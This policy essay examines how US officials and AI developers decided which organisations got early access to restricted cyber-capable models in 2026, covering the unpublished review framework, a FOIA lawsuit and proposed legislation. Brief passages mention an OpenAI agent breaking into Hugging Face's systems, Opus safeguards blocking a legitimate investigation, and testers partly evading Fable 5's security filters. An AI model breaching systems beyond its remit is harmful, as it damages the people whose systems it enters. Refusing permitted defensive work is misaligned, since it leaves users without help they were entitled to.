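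On 17 July, however, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter who said the administration had taken new steps to dictate which companies and other bodies could use the latest models. A White House official again told CNBC that the administration did not provide approvals for private companies' releases.

These accounts are partly compatible. The official was talking about the release of a model, and CNBC's sources about the names of its users. A developer might be free to put a model on general sale whenever it liked and still agree that, until then, only customers cleared by the government would have it. But if "scope" includes who gets a limited release, the official's statement is hard to reconcile with the reports.

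The word "voluntary" also needs qualifying. The official cited the executive order as barring mandatory licensing, but the clause provides only that nothing in that section of the order *authorises* a licensing requirement. The order elsewhere preserves agencies' powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used such a power against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order.

Any developer that received a request in late June would have known about that. The commentary on Mondaq argued that taking part might become nearly mandatory in practice, because a developer that stayed out risked damage to its reputation and closer scrutiny on security grounds.

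According to Axios, OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline, so fear of the same treatment cannot fully explain its cooperation. OpenAI also described cooperation as the best way to reach a broad release within weeks. But it opposed making such a process "the long-term default" because, it said, the process kept the best tools from developers, defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI seems to have accepted the request as a one-time compromise, neither choosing freely nor following an order.

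### Gold Eagle

The executive order also directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws with help from the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. The White House announced it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. It receives reports of flaws from across industry and decides which are most urgent. Under the order, it should also coordinate who scans which software, check that reported flaws are real, and help distribute fixes.

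Gold Eagle affects who benefits from a model, though it does not choose who gets access. Suppose that early-access partners find 5,000 serious flaws in a month and the software's maintainers can repair 500. Somebody has to decide which 500 to repair first. A rural hospital without access to any restricted model could gain a great deal or very little, depending on how high its record-keeping software ranks.

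The White House did not name the companies taking part in Gold Eagle or publish their terms, according to Protect Democracy. It also did not identify the programme's legal basis. A 2015 law gives companies that share information about security threats some protection from lawsuits, and a senior official admitted that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without it. The protection was due to expire on 30 September, so Congress had to consider extending it without seeing how the clearinghouse worked.

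### The unpublished framework

The 60 days allowed for the framework ended on 1 August. Two days later an unnamed official told reporters that the framework was finished but declined to describe its contents. The official said that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the White House would "broadcast them to everyone".

The White House showed its AI review framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which went to Washington on 4 August to discuss it. Those present agreed to the arrangement (Fortune, 2026). Forlini (2026) described what they reviewed as the current draft, which suggests that they may still have had some chance to suggest changes. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that most open-source developers did not get a preview, and that a coalition of groups from left and right wanted the text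 published.

Companies that have read the framework can prepare for a review before they finish a model, while a new competitor has to guess what officials will want. The companies' own criteria had already raised this concern, but an applicant refused by Anthropic could apply to OpenAI or Google, whereas the federal framework may apply to all three.

The framework would exempt lower-cost "open" models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Developers publish open models for others to download and run. A list of approved users would then make little sense, because anyone who has a copy can pass it on. The exemption could still matter to organisations that cannot get on a list, since an open model may be the best one they can use.

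The public and much of the industry still did not know the thresholds for coverage or the names of the trusted partners. The framework was unpublished when CBS News reported on it on 10 September. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed the questions the framework left unanswered, including which companies had been allowed to read it.

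### What the Protect Democracy lawsuit revealed

Protect Democracy describes its mission as preventing a slide towards authoritarian government in the United States. On 7 August it used the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, to ask four agencies for the framework, the terms and participants of the programmes, the criteria for granting access, and the legal authority behind them. It did not ask for the classified test or the threshold at which a model is covered.

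In *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), Protect Democracy asked the agencies for urgent handling. It also asked them, if they had to keep parts of a document secret, to explain how much they were withholding and where in the document it was. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The Commerce and Treasury departments did not answer the request for urgency within the legal deadline of ten days, according to the complaint. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September.

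It argues that the matter is urgent because developers release new models every few weeks or months. If the records took a year to arrive, officials might by then have cleared partners for several more models under rules that outsiders could not examine. The complaint also lists who is affected by the secrecy, including developers, their customers, those customers' clients, rival companies, safety researchers, investors and lawmakers. It mentions open-source developers, who "seemingly have no means" of becoming trusted partners. The list omits employees and trade unions, although a trusted partner's staff may have as much at stake as its investors.

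In September the two sides agreed to narrow the request to four kinds of record. The government answered on 30 October by withholding everything it had found, 30 records amounting to 60 pages. It did have to supply an index describing each record, and this turned out to be more informative than anything the White House had published. The fullest account is in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026):

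| Withheld records | Length | Dates | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| The voluntary framework | 7 pages | 31 July | National security; a law on sharing security information; internal deliberation |
| A draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 pages | 24 May | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling developers which trusted partners were cleared | 46 pages in all | 25 June to 17 September | National security; the same law on sharing security information; confidential business information |

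The 28 messages are the best evidence so far of how the process works. The government said it withheld them because the names came from confidential customer lists, which the Office of the National Cyber Director had received for national security purposes. It appears that developers send in customer lists and the government tells them which customers are cleared for a model.

This arrangement favours existing customers. An organisation that no developer thinks of as a customer has no obvious way onto the list, however badly it needs protection. The regional hospital group in the invented example would have to persuade a developer to put its name forward, or hope that CISA approached it under the other part of the executive order. The phrase "derive from" could allow officials to add names themselves, but nothing public indicates that they have.

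The messages' dates suggest that clearance became routine. The first message is from the day before Mythos 5 returned and GPT-5.6 appeared, and they continue for twelve weeks, averaging one every three days. The last came eleven weeks after the export controls ended and ten weeks after GPT-5.6's general release. The messages average less than two pages, which is enough for a list of names but probably not for much explanation of how officials chose them.

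One of the 28 documents is a letter from the Commerce Department. It may well be Lutnick's letter of 26 June, since the date and description fit. If so, the government is withholding a letter that journalists have already quoted at length, and the only important part still secret is the annex of names.

The index also bears on the dispute over approval. A White House official had told reporters in July that no permission was required or granted, but the government's own description, as Bot Mutiny reports it, is of partners "cleared for pre-release access". The index deserves more weight than an unattributed remark, because the government prepared it for a lawsuit and may have to defend it before a judge. However, it does not record how many organisations officials refused, so it does not settle how much power they exercised. They had a veto if they regularly struck names off customer lists,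 but the developers were still choosing in practice if officials returned every list unchanged.

At least one report suggests that officials cared which particular organisations got access. Semafor reported that US officials had objected to Anthropic giving Mythos to partners they considered too closely linked to China, apparently including a South Korean telecommunications company. The report does not establish whether that company lost its access for this reason.

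The government's grounds for secrecy are odd in some ways. The national security exemption covers properly classified information, yet an official had indicated in August that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or classified only part of it. The government cited only the draft executive order as its record of the legal authority for the framework and Gold Eagle, and it refused to release that order too. It listed no record of the terms for joining Gold Eagle.

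The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal and noted that it came despite the September agreement. By early December, no one had reported a court ruling on the exemptions or a release of the records. The trusted-partner process may have changed since the last message in the index, and its current membership is unknown. Public information about the autumn comes mainly from the companies' own rules, such as Anthropic's provision for joint review with the government in its top tier.

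### Testing a model and choosing its users

Several public bodies examined these models before most organisations could use them. For the most part, though, regulators were involved in a different decision from the one about who got access.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the US Commerce Department, examined GPT-5.6 before its general release. OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Axios reported that Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model. The centre's results could therefore help determine when the model became generally available. There is no report that the centre recommended any of the 20 or so organisations that got early access.

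The Commerce Department is unusual in having a part in both decisions, because it contains the testing centre and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which issued the June directive. A finding by the centre could lead to a restriction by the bureau. The department has not said whether this happened in June, and published accounts attribute the suspension to warnings from Amazon and other companies.

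Britain's AI Security Institute had even less influence over access. In the weeks before launch, it was one of the organisations that helped Anthropic test the Fable 5 safeguards at issue. The directive then barred foreign nationals from the model and, as Anthropic described it, made no exception for allied governments or their testers. The ban would therefore have covered the institute's British staff.

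| Body | Part it played | Known influence on who got access |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency | Decides which models are covered; helped design the framework | Strong over whether a model needs a list; unclear over names |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | Asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6; received customer lists | Strong, though the number of refusals is unknown |
| Commerce Department | Imposed and lifted the export controls | Decisive for Mythos 5 in June |
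| Treasury and CISA | Helped design the framework; work on Gold Eagle | Over criteria, if the framework contains any; unclear over names |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Tested GPT-5.6 | Possibly over when general release began |
| UK AI Security Institute | Tested Fable 5's safeguards | None reported |

The role of financial regulators is less clear. The Treasury had a leading role in designing both the framework and Gold Eagle, so the part of government responsible for the financial system had a formal say in the rules. The order does not mention the Federal Reserve or the agencies that supervise banks, though they could have taken part as "other agencies". It mentions community banks only as organisations to be helped. A bank supervisor might have useful views on which banks most need early access, and on whether giving it to one large bank would leave its smaller competitors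 exposed.

Governments outside the United States depended on the models but had no recognised part in deciding who got access, though they could complain to the US government. Ten days after Glasswing expanded in June, the directive cut off its foreign members, and the 26 June letter restored access only to institutions in the United States. According to Semafor, many foreign governments and companies did not know when they would get the models back, and European officials were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington.

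The published accounts of the suspension do not establish whether officials briefed foreign central banks or the European Union's AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules on general-purpose models. They may well have done so privately. Even a well-briefed regulator would have had little influence, though, because only the Commerce Secretary could change the list of approved organisations. In October, Conner raised the possibility that the unpublished framework would prevent developers from sharing covered models with foreign governments at all. A country in that position could not test a model itself or ask for its hospitals and power companies to be among the first to use it.

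## The case for leaving the choice to developers and security officials

Developers and officials have rarely argued in public against giving workers or the public a say in early access. They have instead defended acting fast, relying on people who understand the risk, and keeping some details secret. Together, their statements and the work of sympathetic security scholars make a case with four premises: that defenders need a short head start, that publishing names or criteria could help attackers, that the developer knows the model best and is accountable for its misuse, and that officials answer to elected leaders.

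The premise about knowledge supports letting the company choose, while the premise about elections supports letting the executive branch of government choose. Both versions of the case rely on the need for speed and secrecy.

### Why defenders want a head start

Anthropic argued for speed when it announced Project Glasswing, saying, "For cyber defenders to come out ahead, we need to act now." According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests for dangerous abilities, said Mythos Preview could find tens of thousands of flaws and write the code to exploit them.

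*Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) gives the fullest defence of selective access, comparing it to quarantine in a pandemic. AI has sped up finding software flaws much more than fixing them, because maintainers must test each fix in case it breaks a working system. If everyone gets the model at once, people will find flaws faster than maintainers can fix them, whereas giving it to defenders first lets them work through some of the backlog before attackers have the same tool.

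There is good evidence that early access helped at least one widely used program, the Firefox browser. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) cites figures from Firefox's maker, Mozilla, which counted 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025. One release contained 271 fixes that came from using Mythos Preview. A month of hearings before anyone could use the model would probably have delayed many of those fixes.

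### How long the head start lasted

The answer depends on what counts as the end of it. These are the main candidates, counted from Anthropic's announcement on 7 April:

| Release | Days after 7 April | Difference from the restricted model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5, April | At most 23 | Comparable ability; a version with fewer safeguards went only to vetted users |
| Claude Fable 5, 9 June | 63 | Similar underlying ability, but a weaker model answered security requests |
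| Kimi K3, 16 July | 100 | Weaker at hacking, with safeguards that did not block attacks |
| Kimi K3 for download, due by 27 July | Up to 111 | The same model, which anyone with enough hardware could run |

All these figures understate the head start somewhat, since many partners had already had Mythos Preview for several weeks.

The exclusive advantage over other companies was brief. Happe and colleagues describe GPT-5.5 as comparable to Mythos Preview, and OpenAI released it the same month. But a rival product with working safeguards does not give attackers what Anthropic was withholding, and Fable 5 was designed not to either. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes separate AI systems that detected security requests and passed them to the older Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's tests, these filters stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive tasks, although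 Britain's AI Security Institute got part of the way towards a general method of evading them.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is the more serious test. It was released on 16 July, according to the British and American government testers (CNBC gives 17 July). Fortune (2026) called it a "Mythos-level model" that had arrived months ahead of schedule, but this overstated its hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a test on 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs inside Chrome. The strongest models used an average of 20 of these flaws to take full control of the target, while Kimi K3 did not do this with any. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

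However, Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once someone had given it initial access. The simulation had no active defenders, so it was probably easier than a real attack. Even so, the head start may have ended soonest for organisations like the regional hospital group in the invented example, few of which were on the early lists.

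The most important factor for security is when attackers get an equally good model that nobody can switch off. The British institute estimated that open models trail the leading ones by four to seven months, according to The Decoder, while Ee and Kraprayoon put the lag at about eight months. On those estimates, an open equivalent of Mythos Preview was due between early August and early December. That is a head start of months, which is short for a task that Anthropic said might take years.

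So the argument from speed is strong for the first list and weaker for later ones. In early April, consulting the public on each of the first fifty or so names might have taken valuable time. But Anthropic added its second group eight weeks later, and outsiders could have debated the criteria for that group while the first partners were at work. The usual reply is that each new model makes the decision urgent again. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, from IAPS, the think tank where Kraprayoon works, cites a British government assessment that AI's hacking abilities double every four months. That pace is a reason to settle the criteria in advance, since one set could cover several models.

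Officials have also been willing to use part of the head start for their own checks. The executive order allows them up to 30 days with a model before trusted partners get it, which is almost half of the 63 days between Mythos Preview and Fable 5. The June export controls kept Mythos 5 from every partner for two weeks. If a government review is worth a delay, the need for speed is not enough reason to reject every other kind of review.

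By November the premise of a few urgent weeks looked even weaker. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who described a debate over whether to keep future frontier models inside the two companies. In August Anthropic was already using a model it called Model 2 heavily in-house and had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). However, Anthropic described Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions, and the debate had not become policy at either company.

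If a developer keeps a model internal for six months, it has time to ask outsiders who should use it next. It may also have a stronger reason to ask, because only the developer benefits directly during that time. Speed would still matter if a rival were about to release something similar.

### What secrecy protects

Attackers could use a published list of partners to decide whom to steal access from. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* reports that at least one group gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors. A complete list would also show which hospitals and utilities lack early access. Published test criteria might help a hostile developer learn what officials look for, or help an applicant fake the right credentials.

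The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (September 2026) called this the strongest argument available to the administration, but noted that the administration had not made it publicly. The following month, the government cited national security when it withheld the framework and the messages about trusted partners.

The Next Web also gives the best objection, which is that a government can publish the outline of a review without publishing the contents of its tests. An attacker learns very little from knowing who conducts a review and how long it takes. Some names also seem safe to publish, since Anthropic named eleven partners and OpenAI named seventeen supporters. A supporter of secrecy could fairly reply that Cisco is already a well-known target, whereas naming a small water company could draw attention to it.

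The need for secrecy is therefore strong for test contents and the names of poorly defended organisations, but weak for the selection criteria and the identity of whoever applies them. Some information also needs to stay secret only for a time. When Anthropic announced Glasswing, it published coded fingerprints of unrepaired flaws and promised to reveal the details after a fix. The fingerprints would let anyone check later that Anthropic had not changed its account. A developer could do the same with its reasons for choosing each partner.

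The need for secrecy is also mainly a reason not to publish the list. It doesn't rule out letting a few outsiders read it in confidence, as company staff and officials already do.

### The developer's knowledge and its commercial interests

A developer has tested its model for longer than anyone else and can see how people use it. Anthropic keeps records of all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread across many requests. It can then cut off a customer who misuses the model. An outside committee would have to rely on the developer for most of this information.

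An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company's responsibility "starts in training" and extends to its own use of models. Happe and colleagues think the person who sets an AI system to work usually bears the main responsibility for the result, but that the model's maker shares it under some ethical theories. They think it is worth discussing proportionate restrictions on access that would last until defenders are better prepared, but warn that gatekeepers could use them unfairly.

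A developer is much more likely to be blamed for admitting the wrong organisation than for leaving out the right one. People will ask why it chose a partner that misuses the model, but if criminals attack a hospital that never got access, few will connect the attack with the developer's decision. This gives a developer good reason to prefer large, familiar organisations, even if it has no interest in their money.

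Excessive caution can do harm. After an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face wanted to investigate with Anthropic's Opus. Opus's safeguards blocked the work, so Hugging Face used an open model instead, according to Happe and colleagues.

Developers also stand to earn money from the organisations they choose. Axios reported that organisations spent the two months after April lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Selective access let Anthropic and OpenAI earn money from models they considered too dangerous to sell generally. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public by September, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* reported that the companies' access lists had often included major business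 customers.

There are two good replies to the charge that developers favoured their customers. A developer loses sales by withholding a model from most buyers, and Anthropic also gave its first partners up to $100 million in credits. Large customers also tend to run systems that many other people depend on, so a developer that cared only about security would choose some of them anyway. The 2026 record shows that developers had a commercial motive and that their lists included customers, but not how much commerce influenced the lists. Nobody has published a comparison of otherwise similar customers and non-customers, though the companies could, since they know whom they refused.

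### Officials, voters and political favouritism

A company's chief executive has no mandate to decide which country's power grid gets protection first. Just Security noted that European allies have asked why a private American company makes decisions that affect their national security. An elected president at least has a mandate from American voters, and officials can weigh military and diplomatic risks that a company may know nothing about. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* supports the executive order by citing new national security considerations, which it says require the federal government and the private sector to coordinate. It also says the administration is "not in the business of picking winners and losers".

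Choosing trusted partners does give them an advantage over competitors, if only for a few weeks. Elections are also a poor check on a list that voters cannot see. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, complained in June that officials were choosing company by company with "No law. No process. No oversight", as O'Brien reported. Her complaint suggests that Congress was not yet effectively examining secret decisions on voters' behalf, though a supporter of executive choice might argue that it can.

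The secrecy also makes political favouritism hard to detect. The administration and Anthropic were already on hostile terms. In March the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and Trump had told federal agencies to stop using its technology. Three months later the administration was deciding which customers could use Anthropic's best model. But a grudge against Anthropic would not explain why the administration also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, and it lifted the export controls after eighteen days.

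None of this shows that an organisation was put on a list or kept off one because of its politics. The reported objection to partners with links to China was an ordinary security concern. Still, the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring while the government withholds the names of the organisations it cleared and doesn't publish how many it refused.

Critics also dispute officials' expertise. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who now works for an AI security company, said that almost nobody in the industry saw a factual basis for the action against Fable. In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Saxe wanted far more people with practical security experience in the discussions behind such decisions. That would widen participation, but only to more experts.

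### When the company and the government disagree

Leaving the choice to developers and security officials jointly is harder to defend when they want different things. In the spring, Anthropic planned to add 70 organisations to Glasswing, and Just Security reported that the administration opposed the plan. Anthropic added about 150 in June after working with the government, so officials may have relented or won undisclosed changes.

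OpenAI's position conflicts more directly with executive choice. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* reported that the company's April action plan rejected restricting powerful security models to a small group of approved partners. In June, OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 in this way at the government's request. Altman told employees that he did not see a government-curated list as sustainable, according to Quartz.

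When the developer and officials disagree, these premises support different answers about who should decide. If the developer's knowledge justifies its choice, officials should overrule it only when they know something it does not, but if the justification is electoral accountability, the developer should not have the final say however well it understands the model. Sending customer lists to Washington for clearance is a compromise between these views. At best it combines technical knowledge with a public check, but at worst the developer proposes only its own customers and the government then removes names without explaining why.

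### Small operators

Selective access also seems to neglect organisations with the weakest defences. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reports that high costs and changing restrictions made it almost impossible for small and medium-sized firms to use the best models consistently. However, the experts consulted for the article did not think that firms needed those models to defend themselves.

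Ee and Kraprayoon argue that a hospital may gain little from a powerful model if it has nobody to supervise the model and cannot interrupt its operations to install repairs. They propose giving early access to companies that already provide security for many customers, having government help turn models into usable tools, and sending engineers to organisations that cannot hire their own. TechInformed reported that OpenAI also planned to reach smaller infrastructure providers.

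This argument is a good answer to the claim that every hospital needs a place on the list. It is a weaker defence of what happened in 2026. Ee and Kraprayoon judged in June that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a concrete strategy for the organisations most in need. They also concede that managed access divides AI "haves and have-nots", delays benefits and makes developers' claims harder to verify. They defend restriction, but think society should decide collectively which abilities warrant it.

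### The five applicants

If the developer chose alone, the bank and the software non-profit would probably get the first two places. Both resemble Anthropic's original partners, and both could start quickly. The third might go to the foreign utility if the developer considered how many people an attack could hurt. The outsourcing firm would be an attractive customer, but it has no special claim on security grounds.

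Officials might reach a different result. The executive order mentions rural hospitals as organisations to help, so the hospital group could take the third place if a developer had nominated it. Terms like those of 26 June, which reopened Mythos 5 only to American institutions, would exclude the utility.

Ee and Kraprayoon's approach would favour the non-profit, because so many companies use its code, and the utility, because power cuts cause immediate and widespread harm. They would probably help the hospital group through a security provider, which could take the last place instead. The bank could wait, and they might ask it to help pay for the others.

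All three approaches give the non-profit access, and expertise is a good guide in that case. They disagree about the bank, the hospital group and the utility, partly because they give different weight to readiness, nationality and the harm an attack would do. A developer would ask whether the outsourcing firm could secure the model, and officials would ask whether the firm was a security risk, but neither would have any particular reason to ask what its claims handlers thought.

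## The case for published rules and open applications

Some people would rather limit discretion over early access than decide who should exercise it. They propose publishing the criteria in advance and admitting every applicant that meets them. Refused applicants would get written reasons and could appeal. The public could comment on the draft rules but would have no say over individual applicants. The companies already publish some criteria for their application schemes, but they reserve the right to refuse anyone and offer no outside appeal.

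### Equal treatment and reasons

The moral argument is that similar applicants should get similar answers. Suppose a developer admits one water company and refuses another of the same size. Without a stated reason, nobody outside the developer can tell whether the decision was based on security, revenue or political connections. If the developer has to tell the second company that its passwords are too weak, the company can fix them, show that the developer is mistaken, or point out that the first company's passwords are no better. Giving reasons also constrains later decisions, because the developer will find it awkward to ignore weak passwords in an applicant it likes.

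This argument doesn't depend on proof of favouritism. Protect Democracy, which is suing for the federal records, alleges in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that the administration has a "documented history" of pitting companies against one another for favourable treatment. This is only a plaintiff's allegation, but published criteria would help honest officials rebut it as much as they would help critics prove it.

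However, equal treatment is only as fair as the criteria. A rule admitting only American organisations would exclude every foreign hospital, even if it were applied consistently. Supporters of published rules therefore need a good way to write them, as well as a promise to apply them consistently.

### The senators' questions

On 3 August, five Democratic senators (Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly) wrote to six senior officials, including the Secretaries of State, the Treasury and Commerce. Senator Schiff's office (2026) published the letter. It contains nine requests for information about how the administration limits access to advanced models, and five of them bear closely on published rules:

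- **Standards.** How do officials decide that a model is risky enough to restrict its release or its customers?
- **Legal authority.** Which laws will they use, and will they again apply export controls to foreigners inside the United States?
- **Responsible officials.** Which agencies and people assess the risk and make the decisions?
- **Outside experts.** Can independent experts take part in the testing, and in what capacity?
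- **Rebuttal and appeal.** Do affected companies get notice, a chance to submit technical evidence, a deadline for the decision and a way to have it reconsidered?

The senators also asked how officials would ensure consistent treatment of developers with comparable models. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

The senators accepted that the administration might have had real security concerns in June. They objected that even a justified restriction does harm if nobody can predict the next one. A company that fears losing an American model without notice may avoid relying on it, or choose a Chinese model instead. As evidence, they noted that the share price of one Chinese developer roughly doubled after the June suspension. This is weak evidence, because share prices move for many reasons and the senators did not show that any customers had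 switched.

The senators' request about appeals comes closest to what supporters of published rules want. But it covers "affected companies", and the senators seem to have had developers in mind, since they also asked about ways to fix a model's faults. A hospital that no developer had nominated would probably not count as an affected company. The senators also did not ask directly how officials choose trusted partners after deciding to restrict a model.

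### The coalition's letter

On 9 September, 28 organisations asked President Trump to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy non-profit, led the effort with the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signatories included Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right, and Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left. No trade union signed, though the National Association of Voice Actors did.

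The coalition accepted that the government might need to withhold some passages for confidentiality or national security, but argued that officials still had an "unequivocal duty" to disclose the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. The framework gives officials early access to very powerful models, and the coalition warned that it also lets them deny or restrict the public's access. The coalition added that Congress needed to see the framework while writing its own AI rules.

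The coalition also warned that secrecy could entrench the largest developers. They would have longer to prepare for a review and might win customers who preferred reviewed models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported that some companies working with open models feared this and were unsure whether they could submit their models. But Nolan also noted that being left out of the framework could help companies trying to catch up, because they would face fewer regulatory obstacles. The overall effect on competition is uncertain.

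Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, all developers that the framework would cover, reviewed a draft and submitted edits in late July, according to Fortune (2026), which cited Politico. A White House official said the administration was also engaging with "many more" companies. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that smaller and open-source companies were generally left out. The coalition's specific request was modest by comparison, since publishing a finished framework would not give anyone else a chance to change it.

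The signatories probably disagree about what the rules should contain. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Nolan that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that he said would be burdensome. Americans for Responsible Innovation has pushed for enforceable federal rules. Its president, Brad Carson, compared AI companies to banks, whose outside auditors need to know what counts as a violation (Rocco, *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*). The signatories can still agree that the rules should be published, but the coalition did not ask for open applications, reasons for refusal or an appeal.

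### The lack of a direct answer

A search in early December 2026 found no public reply to either letter, though officials may have replied privately. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the executive order did not require publication and that the White House declined to comment.

The coalition had suggested publishing the framework with sensitive parts removed. The closest thing to an official answer came on 30 October, in a government letter in the lawsuit over the records. According to Bot Mutiny, the government wrote that it could not reasonably separate out any part for release, and that unauthorised disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Officials thus rejected partial publication, at least in that case.

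The administration's wider policy also moved away from binding rules. On 30 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment at the White House on independent audits and internal controls. Duball described this as sticking with self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

### How notice and comment works

American agencies already have a standard way to involve the public in writing rules. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out the process, known as notice-and-comment rulemaking:

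1. The agency publishes a proposed rule and the legal authority for it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.
2. Anyone may send written comments, usually for 30 to 60 days.
3. The agency considers the comments and publishes a final rule with an explanation. Courts expect it to answer significant objections.
4. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days later. People it harms can ask a court to strike it down, for example because the agency ignored an important problem.

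Suppose an agency proposed that every early-access partner must employ two certified security testers. The software non-profit in the invented example could reply that its maintainers have no certificates but have repaired hundreds of serious flaws, and suggest that the agency accept that record instead. The agency could refuse but would have to explain why. Although this is still only consultation, it gives the non-profit more protection than the public meetings Arnstein described, because a court can check whether the agency took the objection seriously.

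The White House framework did not have to go through notice and comment, largely because it is voluntary. The Administrative Procedure Act requires that process for rules that have the force of law, but not for general statements of policy. It also exempts military and foreign affairs functions, and lets an agency skip the process for good cause, such as an emergency. The president is not an agency under the Act, so Trump could sign the executive order without inviting comments. Even the compulsory export controls were exempt from the normal process, because they were made under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts such decisions.

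Courts sometimes look at how officials use a policy as well as what they call it. If officials treat a policy labelled voluntary as binding, a court may find that it needed public comment. A developer could make this argument about the framework, but it would have to sue officials whose cooperation it wants for its next release.

Notice and comment is slow. Khan, a policy analyst at the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that a 2022 law required companies to report serious cyber incidents, but four years later the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. No agency could run this process for each new model. An agency could instead write standing criteria once and amend them later, or use the emergency exception to issue temporary criteria first and take comments afterwards.

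### Proposals for federal law

Congress could require such a process, and some members have tried to. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft AI bill so that experts and the public could comment before it was introduced, according to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward*. They later co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which was pending in a House committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

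According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act would have a new Commerce Department official write rules for developers through notice and comment, with 180 days for each of the first three sets. The Commerce Secretary could restrict a model in an emergency, but would have to state the basis for the order and the conditions for lifting it. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding of danger. The developer could seek a rapid hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

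Anthropic had none of these protections in June. The Institute for Law & AI argued that the lack of due process was a serious problem even if the export controls were justified, and called for legislation as soon as possible. The bill would also allow intervention only if there were an imminent risk that a model would contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident. If Anthropic was right that the June technique exposed only minor, known flaws, the Secretary would have struggled to meet that standard. But the hearing would be for the developer, not the customers who lost access, and the summary contains no rules for choosing early-access partners.

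OpenAI released its own proposal, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on the day Trump signed the executive order. It argued that representative government should decide how society manages the risks of frontier AI, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation should test the most capable models before public release. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) contrasted this choice of a civilian body with the order's reliance on the NSA.

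The centre could recommend changes but could not block a release. If it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. Developers would have to publish the centre's findings and their responses. They could still share models with researchers and testing partners before or during the review. OpenAI proposed no criteria for choosing early customers. Under a law like this, the public would learn more about a model's risks, but the same people would still decide which hospital or bank gets it first.

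In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) reviewed OpenAI's proposal clause by clause and objected that it called for institutions that could update their standards over time, but did not require notice and comment or a reasoned basis for each change. Open consultation makes it harder for the regulated companies to take control of how standards are updated, and it lets businesses plan ahead. OpenAI expected "policymakers, industry, and technical experts" to refine the details, a list that does not mention the public.

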